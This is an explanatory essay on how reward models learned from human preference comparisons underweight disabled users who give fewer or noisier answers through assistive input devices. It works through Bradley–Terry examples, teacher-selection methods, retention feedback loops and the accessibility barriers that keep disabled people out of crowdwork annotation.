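# Whose values get learned when some users struggle to give feedback

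## How AI systems learn from feedback, and the devices people use to give it

Many AI systems learn how to behave from people's judgments. Developers show someone what the system did, or two things it might do, and record the person's judgment. They use thousands of these judgments to train a scoring function, which then guides the system's behavior. Robots and the large language models behind chatbots both learn this way. Giving a judgment takes some movement, some sight or hearing, and sustained attention, and people differ greatly in how much of each they can manage. So the scoring function may predict some people's preferences better than others' for reasons unrelated to the preferences themselves.

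An engineer fitting a kitchen robot to a woman with a high spinal cord injury might show her two short videos. In one, the robot approaches her wheelchair quickly and stops close by. In the other, it approaches slowly and stops farther away. She chooses the one she prefers, then does the same for dozens more pairs. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) gave ten adults with paralysis a similar task in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. Each answer would be easy with a mouse, but the woman in this example can't hold one, so she answers by blowing into a tube. By the thirtieth pair she is tired, and some of her puffs have registered as the wrong choice. She would like to stop, but the robot will still need a speed at which to approach her wheelchair tomorrow.

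### The reward model

The scoring function, called a reward model, takes in a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's path across a kitchen or a chatbot's reply, and returns one number. A higher number means the model predicts that people will like the behaviour more.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step recipe for language models. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from annotators (the people whose judgments become training data, whether paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users) and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards replies that score well. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer at the end that outputs a score.

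Nobody can report that they like a slow approach "2.0 much", so the training works from choices. The bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two options A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it gives the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a person's answers follow their preferences. Suppose that for the woman in the kitchen the slow approach is worth 2 and the fast one 1. If β is 1, she picks the slow approach 73 percent of the time. If β is 3, she picks it 95 percent of the time, and if β is 0.2, only 55 percent, which is close to a coin toss. Her preference for the slow approach is equally strong in all three cases.

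Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded answers. The computer starts with arbitrary scores, calculates how probable they make the answers, and adjusts them to make the answers more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. Only the gap between two scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. With the scores at 2 and 1 and β at 1, a mistaken puff for the fast approach narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly as a correct answer widens it. A few mistakes can therefore cancel the effect of a larger number of correct answers.

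Lambert's version of the formula leaves out β, which amounts to setting it at 1 for everybody. This common choice matters because a learner can't tell a weak preference from a strong one expressed noisily. A person who picks the slow approach 55 percent of the time might have a gap of 1 and a β of 0.2, or a gap of 0.2 and a β of 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the learner assumes the wrong β. In their simulations, overestimating people's reliability did much more damage than underestimating it. The kitchen numbers show why. If the learner assumes β is 1, a slip towards the fast approach has a probability of 27 percent under the true scores, so the learner can still accept those scores after seeing one. If it assumes β is 3, the same slip has a probability of 5 percent, and the learner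 starts to move away from the true scores.

Their remedy was to estimate β first. They gave people a known goal, asked them to answer as if they held it, and counted how often the answers fitted that goal. When people answered noisily, the estimate worked far better than the default value. But it required twenty extra answers (five for each of four known goals), which is a lot to ask of someone who can give only a few.

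### What the question asks of a person

Pairwise comparison is only one kind of feedback, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a single formula covers nearly all the others. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set, and people become exponentially more likely to choose an option as its reward rises. The choice set is the two videos in a comparison, and every path the person could have steered the robot along in a demonstration. When someone switches a robot off, the choice set is switching it off or letting it carry on.

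But when nobody lists the user's options, the learner has to infer them and may get them wrong, as Jeon and colleagues point out. Disability makes this inference much harder. If a user can move a robot arm in only one direction at a time, her demonstration will be a series of short, straight steps. A learner that counts smooth curves among her options will infer that she prefers a stepped path.

Pairwise comparison takes little physical effort, since the user only has to give one of two signals. Most of the effort goes into watching both options and remembering the first while watching the second. Developers favour pairwise comparison because they assume people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But each comparison conveys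 at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no, according to Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*.

Ranking collects more feedback at once than choosing between two clips. A person who puts four clips in order settles six pairwise comparisons, but they have to keep all four in mind and usually have to drag items around a screen.

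To give a rating, a person scores one behaviour, say with a 7, instead of comparing two. This requires each person to use their own scale consistently, and scales differ between people. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating levels for the same kind of material. A slider can also show how much better one option is than another. Wilde and colleagues found that robots learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices, in simulations and in two user studies. Sliders may work less well than buttons for someone with a tremor, because a shaky drag leaves the slider in the wrong place, while a shaky press still lands on a large button.

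Demonstrations and corrections are the most physically demanding kinds of feedback. The user demonstrates a task by steering the robot through all of it. Correcting the robot means taking hold of its arm and pushing it, which takes strength, reach and good timing. Both can be very informative, but only if the person can perform them well. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very unreliably, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations.

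Free language differs from other kinds of feedback because one remark, such as "Come in slower, and not on my left", can convey as much as many comparisons, and the user has to watch only one clip. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that robots learned almost twice as fast, in elapsed time, from such remarks as from pairwise comparisons. However, the user has to find the words and then express them.

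Bıyık also describes a tradeoff in all of these formats. Easier feedback tends to give the robot less information at a time, so the robot needs more rounds of it, and enough rounds become a burden too. Whether a format counts as easy also depends on what one measures. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and defined the ease of feedback as the mental effort and time it takes. They list fatigue among the related terms, but their definition leaves out physical effort. That omission is reasonable for most annotators, since clicking takes them almost no effort.

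### Devices for people who can't click

A person's judgment reaches the learner through the feedback channel, which consists of the question format and the input device.

A sip-and-puff device is a tube that the user breathes into. It distinguishes four actions: soft sip, hard sip, soft puff and hard puff. People with high spinal cord injuries often use one because they can't work a joystick, the usual control for a powered wheelchair. Four signals are plenty for choosing "left video or right video", but very few for steering a robot arm that can move in three directions, rotate in three more, and open or close its gripper. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall used the standard workaround, in which a hard sip or puff switches the arm to a different kind of movement and a soft one moves it forwards or backwards within that kind.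 Two people with spinal cord injuries used it to take a cup from a shelf and set it on a table. Without computer assistance, one of them needed 34 and 49 switches in two attempts, which took about two to three minutes each. The other needed well over a hundred switches and seven to nine minutes per attempt. Users sometimes produce a hard puff when they mean a soft one, and engineers can estimate how often with an input distortion model.

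A head array is a set of switches, usually three, mounted around a wheelchair's headrest. The user presses them by moving the head left, right or back. It suits people who can move their head reliably but have little use of their hands, and it can replace a mouse. It doesn't suit everyone in that group, though. *A Robust Kalman Algorithm to Facilitate Human-Computer Interaction* summarises a comparison in which Man and colleagues tried a head array, a head-tracking camera, an eye tracker and a switch-scanning system with two students who had cerebral palsy with involuntary movements. Both students were most accurate with the scanning system.

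A gaze interface follows the eyes with a camera and selects whatever the user looks at for long enough. This delay, called "dwell time", keeps the interface from activating everything the user glances at, which designers call the Midas touch problem, but it makes the system feel slower. Gaze matters most for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys voluntary movement but spares the eyes until very late. The two men with ALS who took part in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* could not speak or use their limbs, and both typed with their eyes every day. In the low-tech equivalent, a caregiver holds up a transparent letter board and works out which letter the patient is looking at. According to *Electrooculography-based continuous eye-writing recognition system for efficient assistive communication systems*,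 this is still the most common method for such patients.

The number of choices a gaze screen can offer depends on how steadily the user can look. Loke, Barsoum and colleagues, in *Characterizing Eye Gaze for Assistive Device Control*, tested ten people with spinal cord injuries and one with ALS. Most could hold their gaze for two seconds on targets wider than five degrees of visual angle, a little over five centimetres at the distance they sat. A few dozen targets of that size would fit on the study's screen. But some people can't use a gaze screen at all. The woman in *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome with A Custom-Made Switch-Operated Voice-Scanning Communicator* couldn't keep her eyes on a target for more than half a second, so researchers built her a scanner she operated with a switch.

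Single-switch scanning needs only one reliable movement, such as that of a hand, the chin or the tongue. The screen highlights one row of options after another until the user presses the switch, then steps along that row until the user presses again. At one second per step, a letter in the third row and fourth column takes seven seconds, and a five-letter word with its space takes about forty. Many people in scanning studies have cerebral palsy, and others have locked-in syndrome or ALS. Eye trackers have since replaced switches for many users, according to *Telling tales*, a paper on the design of communication aids.

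Typing speed is a rough way to compare input devices. Koester and Arthanat's *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments* pooled results from 39 studies. It has no separate average for gaze, so the gaze figure below comes from *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, which puts natural speech at 125 to 185 words per minute.

| Input method | Distinct signals | Words per minute |
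|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Any word | 15.4 |
| Physical keyboard | One per key | 12.5 |
| Gaze interface | A few dozen screen targets | 8 to 10 |
| Head array | Usually three | No pooled figure; 4.6 for people who steer a cursor with the head |
| Sip-and-puff | Four | Depends on how breaths code for letters |
| Switch scanning | One, sometimes two | 1.7 |

Speeds varied widely around the averages, with keyboard users in the review typing from about 1 to 48 words per minute. Koester Performance Research's *Review article*, which summarizes a later review of typing speeds in 57 studies, concludes that today's methods help people take part but could be improved.

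At these speeds, which feedback format is easiest depends on the device. A fifty-word comment on the robot takes a little over three minutes by speech recognition and about half an hour by scanning, while a pairwise comparison takes a scanning user one well-timed press. So a format that is easier for someone who can talk may be the worst choice for someone who can't.

### Measuring burden

Burden is the time, physical effort and mental effort that giving feedback takes. Researchers usually measure it by time on task, which is how long the person takes, and by the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Straight after a task, the person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers report the six ratings separately or combine them into one score, commonly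 out of 100, where higher means more workload.

People who take longer at a task can still report a much lower workload. In the cup-fetching study by Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, the faster participant, a woman who had driven a powered wheelchair for twenty years, reached the goal both times without assistance and scored her workload at 52.3. The slower participant, a confident man who liked video games, hit things eleven times, failed one of the two attempts and took about three times as long, but scored his workload at 8.8. Loke and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale, with scores for the same eye-tracking tasks ranging from zero to nearly the maximum. TLX scores are best used to compare two formats for the same person, and they look close to useless for finding out which of two people struggles more.

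Both measures also leave out the people with the heaviest burden. Loke and colleagues had to check beforehand that every participant could use the eye tracker. People who can't operate the device have no recorded time or score, so they don't raise the average.

### One user or many

The effect of one person's poor feedback depends on who else is giving feedback. An assistive robot may learn only from the person it serves. If her answers are few or garbled, the robot will suit her badly, for example by coming too close or announcing itself too often. But nobody else's preferences have displaced hers, and she can at least notice the problem because she experiences the result.

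Developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them. The standard training objective averages over comparisons without regard to who made them, so someone who manages ten answers has a twentieth of the influence of someone who gives two hundred, and less still if half of the ten are slips. The finished model may work well for most people, and no single user could tell from using it whose answers were missing. The people who give the feedback are also mostly not the people affected by the result. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models. He lists among the field's open questions who those workers are and how many it would take to represent a population. AI-generated judgments have replaced some of the human feedback, though by his account the leading laboratories still treat human preference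 data as a competitive advantage.

People disagree about what to do. The most direct proposal is to recruit more disabled people as annotators. Engineers who build assistive devices would rather model each user's input mistakes and infer the answer the person meant to give. Another approach changes the question so that a useful answer takes less effort. A more statistical approach reweights the answers it gets so that people who can give only a few still count. Others think annotators needn't resemble users, as long as they carefully apply well-written instructions.

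## How fewer or noisier answers reduce a person's influence

All five proposals respond to the fact that pooled training ignores who gave each answer. A person's influence on the reward model therefore depends on how many answers they give and how reliably those answers match what they want. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) points out that public datasets of human preferences typically don't record who gave each answer.

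### One pair of options, two groups of people

Take the simplest possible dataset, in which everyone compares the same two options: a robot that approaches fast and one that approaches slowly. Let d be the fitted score of the fast approach minus that of the slow one, and leave β at 1, as developers usually do. Each recorded "fast" adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−d)), and each recorded "slow" adds ln(1 + e^d). The total penalty is smallest when the model's predicted probability of "fast" equals the share of answers that were "fast":

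1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = "fast" answers / all answers

Solving for d gives

d = ln("fast" answers / "slow" answers)

which is the log-odds of the pooled answers. If 60 answers out of 100 favour the fast approach, d is ln(60/40), or 0.41. The number of people appears nowhere in the formula. Sixty people could have given those 60 answers, or one person with a free afternoon.

Much the same happens with many options. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider an ideal case with unlimited data and a model free to score each option separately. Each option's average predicted win rate then matches its actual one, so the model ranks options by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the rule also applies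 when annotators differ in ways the data don't record. But unlike an election with one ballot per voter, a preference dataset counts every answer, so people who answer more have more influence.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size. Everyone in group A scores the fast approach 1 point above the slow one, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they choose fast 73.1 percent of the time. Everyone in group B scores it 1.5 points below, so they choose fast 18.2 percent of the time.

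Suppose each group gives 100 answers. On average, A contributes 73.1 answers for fast and B contributes 18.2, which makes 91.3 out of 200, or 45.7 percent. The fitted difference is ln(0.457/0.543) = −0.17, so the slow approach wins. That seems a reasonable outcome, since the groups are equally large and B feels more strongly. (The average of the two true differences is −0.25. The fit doesn't recover it exactly, but it gets the sign right.)

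Now suppose B's members tire sooner. In the kitchen study by Shankar and colleagues, participants completed about 41 of the full set of 153 pairwise comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. If we use those numbers, A gives 153 answers and B gives 41, all about the same pair. A contributes 153 × 0.731 = 111.9 answers for the fast approach and B contributes 41 × 0.182 = 7.5. The total is 119.4 out of 194, or 61.5 percent. The fitted difference is ln(0.615/0.385) = +0.47, which favors the fast approach even though no one's preferences have changed.

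In the final case, both users give 100 answers again, but B's input device flips one answer in five. Of the 18.2 answers B intends for fast, 80 percent, or 14.6, are recorded correctly. Of the 81.8 B intends for slow, 20 percent, or 16.4, are recorded as fast. B therefore appears to choose fast 31 percent of the time. The pooled share for fast is (73.1 + 31.0)/200 = 52 percent, and the fitted difference is ln(0.52/0.48) = +0.08, so the fast approach wins again, narrowly.

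| Case | A's answers for fast | B's recorded answers for fast | Pooled share | Fitted difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts, no flips | 73.1 of 100 | 18.2 of 100 | 45.7% | −0.17 | Slow |
| B gives fewer answers | 111.9 of 153 | 7.5 of 41 | 61.5% | +0.47 | Fast |
| B's device flips 20% | 73.1 of 100 | 31.0 of 100 | 52.0% | +0.08 | Fast |
| Both problems at once | 111.9 of 153 | 12.7 of 41 | 64.2% | +0.58 | Fast |

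Moderate differences in the number or accuracy of answers can reverse the result. The slow approach loses once B gives fewer than about 73 answers for every 100 from A, or once the device flips more than about 14 percent of B's answers.

The second case illustrates volume weighting, in which a person's influence depends on how many answers they give. The Stanford course text Machine Learning from Human Preferences, in its chapter *Whose?*, gives group A's weight as n_A / (n_A + n_B), where n is the number of answers. Here that weight is 153/194, or 79 percent. The fitted difference would be the same if group A were a single person who gave all 153 answers and group B were 41 people who gave one each.

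Flips, unlike missing answers, move a group's recorded answers towards an even split. A flip rate of f multiplies the group's distance from 50 percent by 1 − 2f. At a flip rate of 20 percent, B keeps 60 percent of its influence, and at 50 percent it keeps none. The effects of fewer answers and flips multiply, so someone who gives 41 answers through a device that flips a fifth of them has about 16 percent of the influence of someone who feels just as strongly and gives 153 answers with no flips.

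The 20 percent rate is invented, and real rates vary with the device and the person, but it seems plausible. Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's preference labels were wrong 12 to 37 percent of the time, and their own simulations include accidental errors of up to 20 percent. The example also assumes that flips affect both answers equally often. A device that turned "slow" into "fast" more often than the reverse would do B more harm.

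### From a small gap to a decision

A robot that picks whichever approach scores higher will come in fast every time, even though the fitted difference of +0.08 looks like a near tie.

Language models respond less abruptly because they produce a mixture of replies. Training shifts this mixture towards high-scoring replies, by an amount that depends on a setting the developer chooses. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal case, in which training multiplies each reply's original probability by e raised to the power of the reply's score times the setting. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.08, a setting of 1 moves the split to 52–48, and a setting of 10 moves it to 69–31. At a high setting, a small error in the reward model can therefore cause a large error in the chatbot's replies.

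Many developers also collect several answers to each comparison and keep only the majority's choice before fitting a model. In the second case above, a majority vote over all 194 answers would record "fast" and discard the 75 or so answers for "slow".

Even when those answers stay in, the model can't represent what they mean. A single score difference of +0.47 implies that people choose fast 62 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model attributes the other 38 percent to randomness. Halpern and colleagues point out that the whole approach treats annotators as interchangeable, and so treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. But Group B wants the robot to slow down, and most of its answers reflect that preference rather than mistakes.

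### How much one answer can convey

A flipped answer does a second kind of damage, which remains even if the engineers know about the flips. A clean yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the device flips answers at random at rate f, the most that an answer can carry is

1 − H(f), where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty that the flips add. A flip rate of 10 percent removes almost half of the information an answer could carry. At 20 percent, H is 0.72 bits, which leaves at most 0.28 bits per answer. A user with that flip rate needs at least 3.6 answers to convey as much as one clean answer could, and 41 of their answers carry no more than about 11 bits in total.

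An engineer who knows the flip rate can correct the bias in the example, since 31 percent recorded implies 18 percent intended. The correction doesn't restore the lost information, so the estimate of what B wants will centre on the right value but vary more from one batch of answers to the next. Reducing that variation requires more answers from people who already struggle to give them.

### Who gets asked

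The number of answers each group gives often depends on whom the system or its developers choose to ask. A reasonable-sounding rule is to ask whoever gives the most information for the least money or time.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) formalises the choice of when to ask for feedback and whom to ask. Each "teacher", meaning someone who provides feedback, has a rationality parameter β and a cost per question. At every step, the system either acts on what it has learned so far or incurs a teacher's cost to get one noisy comparison. A planning algorithm makes this choice by looking several steps ahead.

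In one experiment, a simulated recommender had to learn which kinds of research paper a student would find relevant by consulting three professors. One answered at random, one was barely better than random, and one was almost always right. A system that could choose which professor to ask learned the relevance scores much more accurately than one that was assigned a professor at random. The standard way of training language models resembles random assignment, so it would benefit from choosing whom to ask.

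Shankar's participants needed about 44 seconds per comparison, including the time to watch the videos. If a selector chooses teachers by weighing the time they take against how often their recorded answers fit the scores, the woman with the sip-and-puff device is likely to look slow and unreliable beside someone with a mouse. The selector will then tend to send its questions to other teachers.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask. A perfectly consistent teacher who prefers A to B will choose A every time, so the learner can't tell how much better A is. A slightly inconsistent teacher sometimes chooses B when the two are close, and the learner can estimate the gap from how often that happens. In their simulations, with 21 teachers of known reliability, the algorithm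 choosing whom to ask started with the most consistent teachers to learn which option was better, then moved to noisier ones to learn by how much. This worked better than always asking the most consistent teacher.

Whether noisy answers are informative depends on where the noise comes from. In Barnett and colleagues' paper, teachers make more mistakes when the options are close in value, so their mistakes reveal something about the size of the gap. A device that misreads a fifth of all puffs does so whether the user mildly prefers the slow approach or is frightened of the fast one, so its errors reveal nothing about the gap. An inconsistent judge might have the advantage of being asked more questions late in training, but a consistent judge with an unreliable device would not.

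Both papers assume that all the teachers share the same preferences and differ only in how well they express them. Under that assumption, asking the quickest, most consistent people is harmless, because their answers reflect preferences everyone shares. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave differing values outside the scope of their work. If the groups want different things, the same algorithm learns the preferences of whoever is easiest to ask.

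Another kind of active learning selects questions rather than people, choosing those the model is most uncertain about. Machine Learning from Human Preferences warns that this can also leave out minorities, because a well-represented group with complicated preferences may generate the most uncertainty. That could happen, but the argument is weaker than the one about cost. A model that tracks groups separately should be most uncertain about the group it has the least data on, so more questions would go to that group. The risk is greater when the model doesn't distinguish between groups.

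Developers also have to decide whose answers to believe. Chhan and colleagues' method has several people answer the same questions, works out how reliable each person is from the pattern of agreement among them, and weights their votes accordingly. In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people, it beat a simple majority vote about 90 percent of the time, usually by no more than four percentage points. But it assumes that most of the crowd wants the same thing.

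Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people judging a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to run forwards and four wanted it to jump high. The two groups' weights fell on either side of a line near zero, so the votes of the four who wanted jumping counted for little, or even against the option they had chosen. The researchers see these weights as a way to find minorities, and in a larger simulated crowd they separated the two groups and recovered each one's preferences almost perfectly. But a developer who only wants the combined vote would discount a person with unusual needs just as they would a careless worker. The method also requires every person to answer every question, which excludes anyone who has to stop early.

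### Behaviour mistaken for preference

In all of these cases, a learner records what someone did and treats it as what they wanted. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for situations like this, where the real goal depends on a mental state that the learner has to infer from behaviour. A recommender system predicts clicks to identify preferences, but people often click mindlessly. A system trained on a radiologist's diagnoses will learn the ones made at the end of a long shift along with the careful ones.

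The Stanford text takes up the idea and writes it as

P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M)

where B is behaviour, M is the mental state and C is the context, such as fatigue or available time. Two people with the same preferences can behave differently because their contexts differ, and a learner that ignores C will put the difference down to M.

Its example is an AI assistant that learns from academics' peer reviews. Reviewer A, a senior professor with a light teaching load, writes 800 words per review. Reviewer B, a postdoc who works 60 hours a week and reviews at midnight, writes 400. A designer might conclude that A is twice as thorough and collect twice as much data from A, even though B may know just as much about the subject.

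In the kitchen, C includes the tube, the wheelchair and how tired the woman is by the thirtieth pair. If she stops there, a system might record that she has no strong views on the remaining pairs. If she writes "too fast" where another user writes a paragraph, it might treat her as caring less. Her demonstrations have the same problem because they show only the movements her device allows.

Context doesn't always distort feedback. Some people stop answering because they don't care. But a short or noisy record looks the same whether a person doesn't care or struggles to answer, so more data of the same kind won't show which is true.

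### How poor service can reduce feedback

The same text describes how a small disadvantage might grow. People who get good help from a system use it more, and their use supplies more training data, so the system gets better at helping them. People who get poor help drift away and supply less. In symbols, let q be the number of questions that go to a group and a the quality of service the group receives:

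q(t+1) ∝ a(t)

a(t+1) = f(q(t+1))

The function f describes how quality depends on the amount of data. The *Whose Preferences?* slides from the course Machine Learning from Human Preferences illustrate the result with an advantage that grows from 10 percent to 40 percent over 15 rounds.

Nobody measured this illustration in a real system, and its result depends heavily on the shape of f. The text assumes that f is superlinear, meaning that twice the data gives more than twice the quality, and suggests f(x) = x^1.2 as an example. After T rounds, the ratio between the two groups' quality is the starting ratio raised to the power 1.2^T. With a starting ratio of 1.1 and 15 rounds, that comes to about 4.3, an advantage of more than 300 percent. For the advantage to end up at 40 percent, the exponent in f has to be about 1.09. With an exponent of 1, the advantage stays at 10 percent, and with anything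 below 1 it shrinks towards nothing.

Machine learning usually has diminishing returns, so the thousandth answer teaches the model less than the tenth did. This corresponds to an exponent below 1, which means the loop, as formulated in the text, would normally correct itself.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give a better reason to worry that doesn't depend on superlinear learning. In their setup, some new users from every group join each round, and existing users are more likely to leave the worse the system serves them. The developers then retrain one shared model on whoever remains. A change to that model that helps one group can hurt another.

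Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest case has two equally large groups and a model that must output a single number. One group wants −1 and the other wants +1. The model starts at 0, which serves both equally. If slightly more of the +1 group happen to stay, the next model moves a little above 0. That suits the +1 group better and the other group worse, so the imbalance grows. Hashimoto and colleagues derive the condition under which it keeps growing, which depends on how sharply people react to worse service. With squared error and one natural choice of leaving rate, the fair starting point is unstable, and the model drifts until it serves one group and neglects the other. In a separate simulation, two groups started with similar, high accuracy, and after 500 rounds one of them had almost disappeared from the data.

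Hashimoto and colleagues also tried to estimate how real people would react. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk copied out tweets with the help of an autocomplete system, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. Some got tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English, and the systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. The researchers fed the 1,000 responses into their model to simulate how many users would leave. In the simulation, retention for the African-American English group was about 70 percent with ordinary training and 85 percent when training gave extra weight to poorly predicted text. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) also assumes that people leave systems that work poorly for them, and gives the example of users dropping a speech recognition product that makes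 too many mistakes.

The loop also depends on the same people using the system and giving it feedback. This is true of a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings and of an assistive robot, although a robot with only one user has no second group for its model to drift towards. It is mostly untrue of paid annotators, who keep working even if the finished chatbot suits them badly.

### When everyone wants the same thing

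Fewer or noisier answers don't change the outcome if people agree. If group B had the same preference as group A, a difference of +1, the fitted difference would be +1 whether B gave 153 answers, 41 or none. If B's device randomly flipped 20 percent of its answers and the groups gave equal numbers, the difference would fall to +0.78, but fast would still win. Enough answers from other people would make up for the flips.

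Disagreement can also disappear because the options improve. When Chhan and colleagues trained the hopping robot for longer, it learned to run forwards and jump high at the same time. The two groups then gave the same answers, so the method could no longer tell them apart.

Losing answers from people who find it hard to give them biases the estimate only when those people want different things, on average, from people who find it easy. People within each group can still disagree. For example, if half of each group liked the robot to move fast, losing most of one group's answers would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

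How often that happens depends on the question. It should hardly ever happen when the question is whether a chatbot added up a bill correctly. For much of what annotators judge, it's hard to tell. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers on three well-known language model projects disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from real differences of opinion. Assistive robots are a clearer case. As Shankar and colleagues explain, someone with a spinal cord injury may need a robot to stay farther away to protect their wheelchair, and to approach more slowly so that they feel secure. The same injury can also mean that the person has to give their answers through a tube.

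## The case for bringing more disabled people into the annotator pool

A person who gives no answers has no influence on a pooled reward model, and no later step in training can fix that. Correcting for device errors and giving extra weight to short records both require at least a few answers. The most direct proposal is therefore to recruit more disabled people into the pool and remove whatever keeps them from signing up, working and getting paid.

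The case for recruiting more disabled annotators applies to language models and other systems that learn from many people. An assistive robot that learns from its one user already has the right annotator.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt use ideas from the philosophy of science to make the general case for a varied pool in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*. They argue that people with different viewpoints catch errors that a uniform group would share, and that what people notice depends partly on their place in society. For example, they say, explanations of primate hierarchies centred on males until more women entered primatology and paid attention to the females. Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. A sighted annotator may prefer a reply laid out as a large table, without knowing how tedious it is to listen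 to one cell by cell.

Disabled people are often left out of labelling even the datasets meant to help them. According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), they typically supply the data, and crowd workers who don't know their communities often label it. For that paper, researchers instead worked with people who stutter to write guidelines for labelling stuttered speech.

Some labels don't require experience of disability. *VLAN* (2026) describes a navigation dataset whose labels record which obstacles block a wheelchair, a four-legged robot or a drone. The paper argues that annotators needn't be disabled, because whether a wheelchair fits through a gap follows from the measurements. That seems right, but measurements don't determine how close a robot can come before the person in the wheelchair feels crowded, which a reward model also has to learn.

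### What keeps people out of crowdwork

Much of the evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small paid tasks for anyone who qualifies. The main studies date from 2015 to 2022, and professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, so the numbers below describe past conditions. But the barriers are simple, and any platform with the same rules would have them.

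Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork?*, interviewed eight disabled crowdworkers and nine job coaches, and surveyed 631 disabled adults. One barrier was the CAPTCHA people had to solve to open an account. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and it typically asks the visitor to read distorted letters or make out words in a noisy recording. W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, points out in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2018) that the picture version asks blind, visually impaired and dyslexic people to do what they are least able to do, and the audio version does the same to deaf people. Another version of the document adds that puzzles designed for several attempts shut out many people with anxiety disorders or learning disabilities.

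CAPTCHAs also reappeared during the work. TurkerView, a forum for Mechanical Turk workers, lists a script that counts down to the next CAPTCHA, assuming one appears about every 35 tasks. At that rate, someone who gave 200 judgments as separate tasks would see five. Entering six characters by single-switch scanning takes about forty seconds if the person can read them and makes no mistakes.

The tasks were often badly built. Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, saved the first 100 surveys they found on Mechanical Turk that required no special qualifications. They ran an automatic checker on the first page of each to test for Level A, the most basic level of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0, the standard rules for making websites usable by disabled people. Only two surveys passed. In 95, a screen reader (software that reads a page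 aloud) couldn't identify what some form fields were for. In 56, a form had no submit button, so pressing Enter might not send it, which affects people who rely on a keyboard because they can't use a mouse.

A fault that software flags doesn't always stop people, and an experienced screen-reader user can sometimes guess what an unlabelled box is for. But 56 may be too low a count for people with motor impairments, because in 93 surveys the code didn't connect the form's labels to its buttons and boxes. Swaminathan and colleagues note that a connected label gives the user a larger area to click, which helps someone who has trouble hitting a small target.

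Swaminathan and colleagues also checked 12 transcription tasks by hand and found that five were impossible to finish with a keyboard alone. One audio task put all its instructions in a picture with no text description. A blind worker could have transcribed the recording but had no way to find out what the requester wanted. Because requesters build their own tasks, Amazon couldn't have solved the problem just by fixing its own pages.

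Time limits cause problems for disabled workers even when the task page works. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 1,000 workers, then ran a second survey and interviews with disabled workers. They found that the time allowed and the way tasks were presented often didn't suit disabled people and caused them anxiety. If a batch of comparisons takes most people 15 minutes and the requester allows 25, someone who works at half the usual speed will have done only five-sixths of it when it expires, so they won't be paid and the developer won't receive any of their answers.

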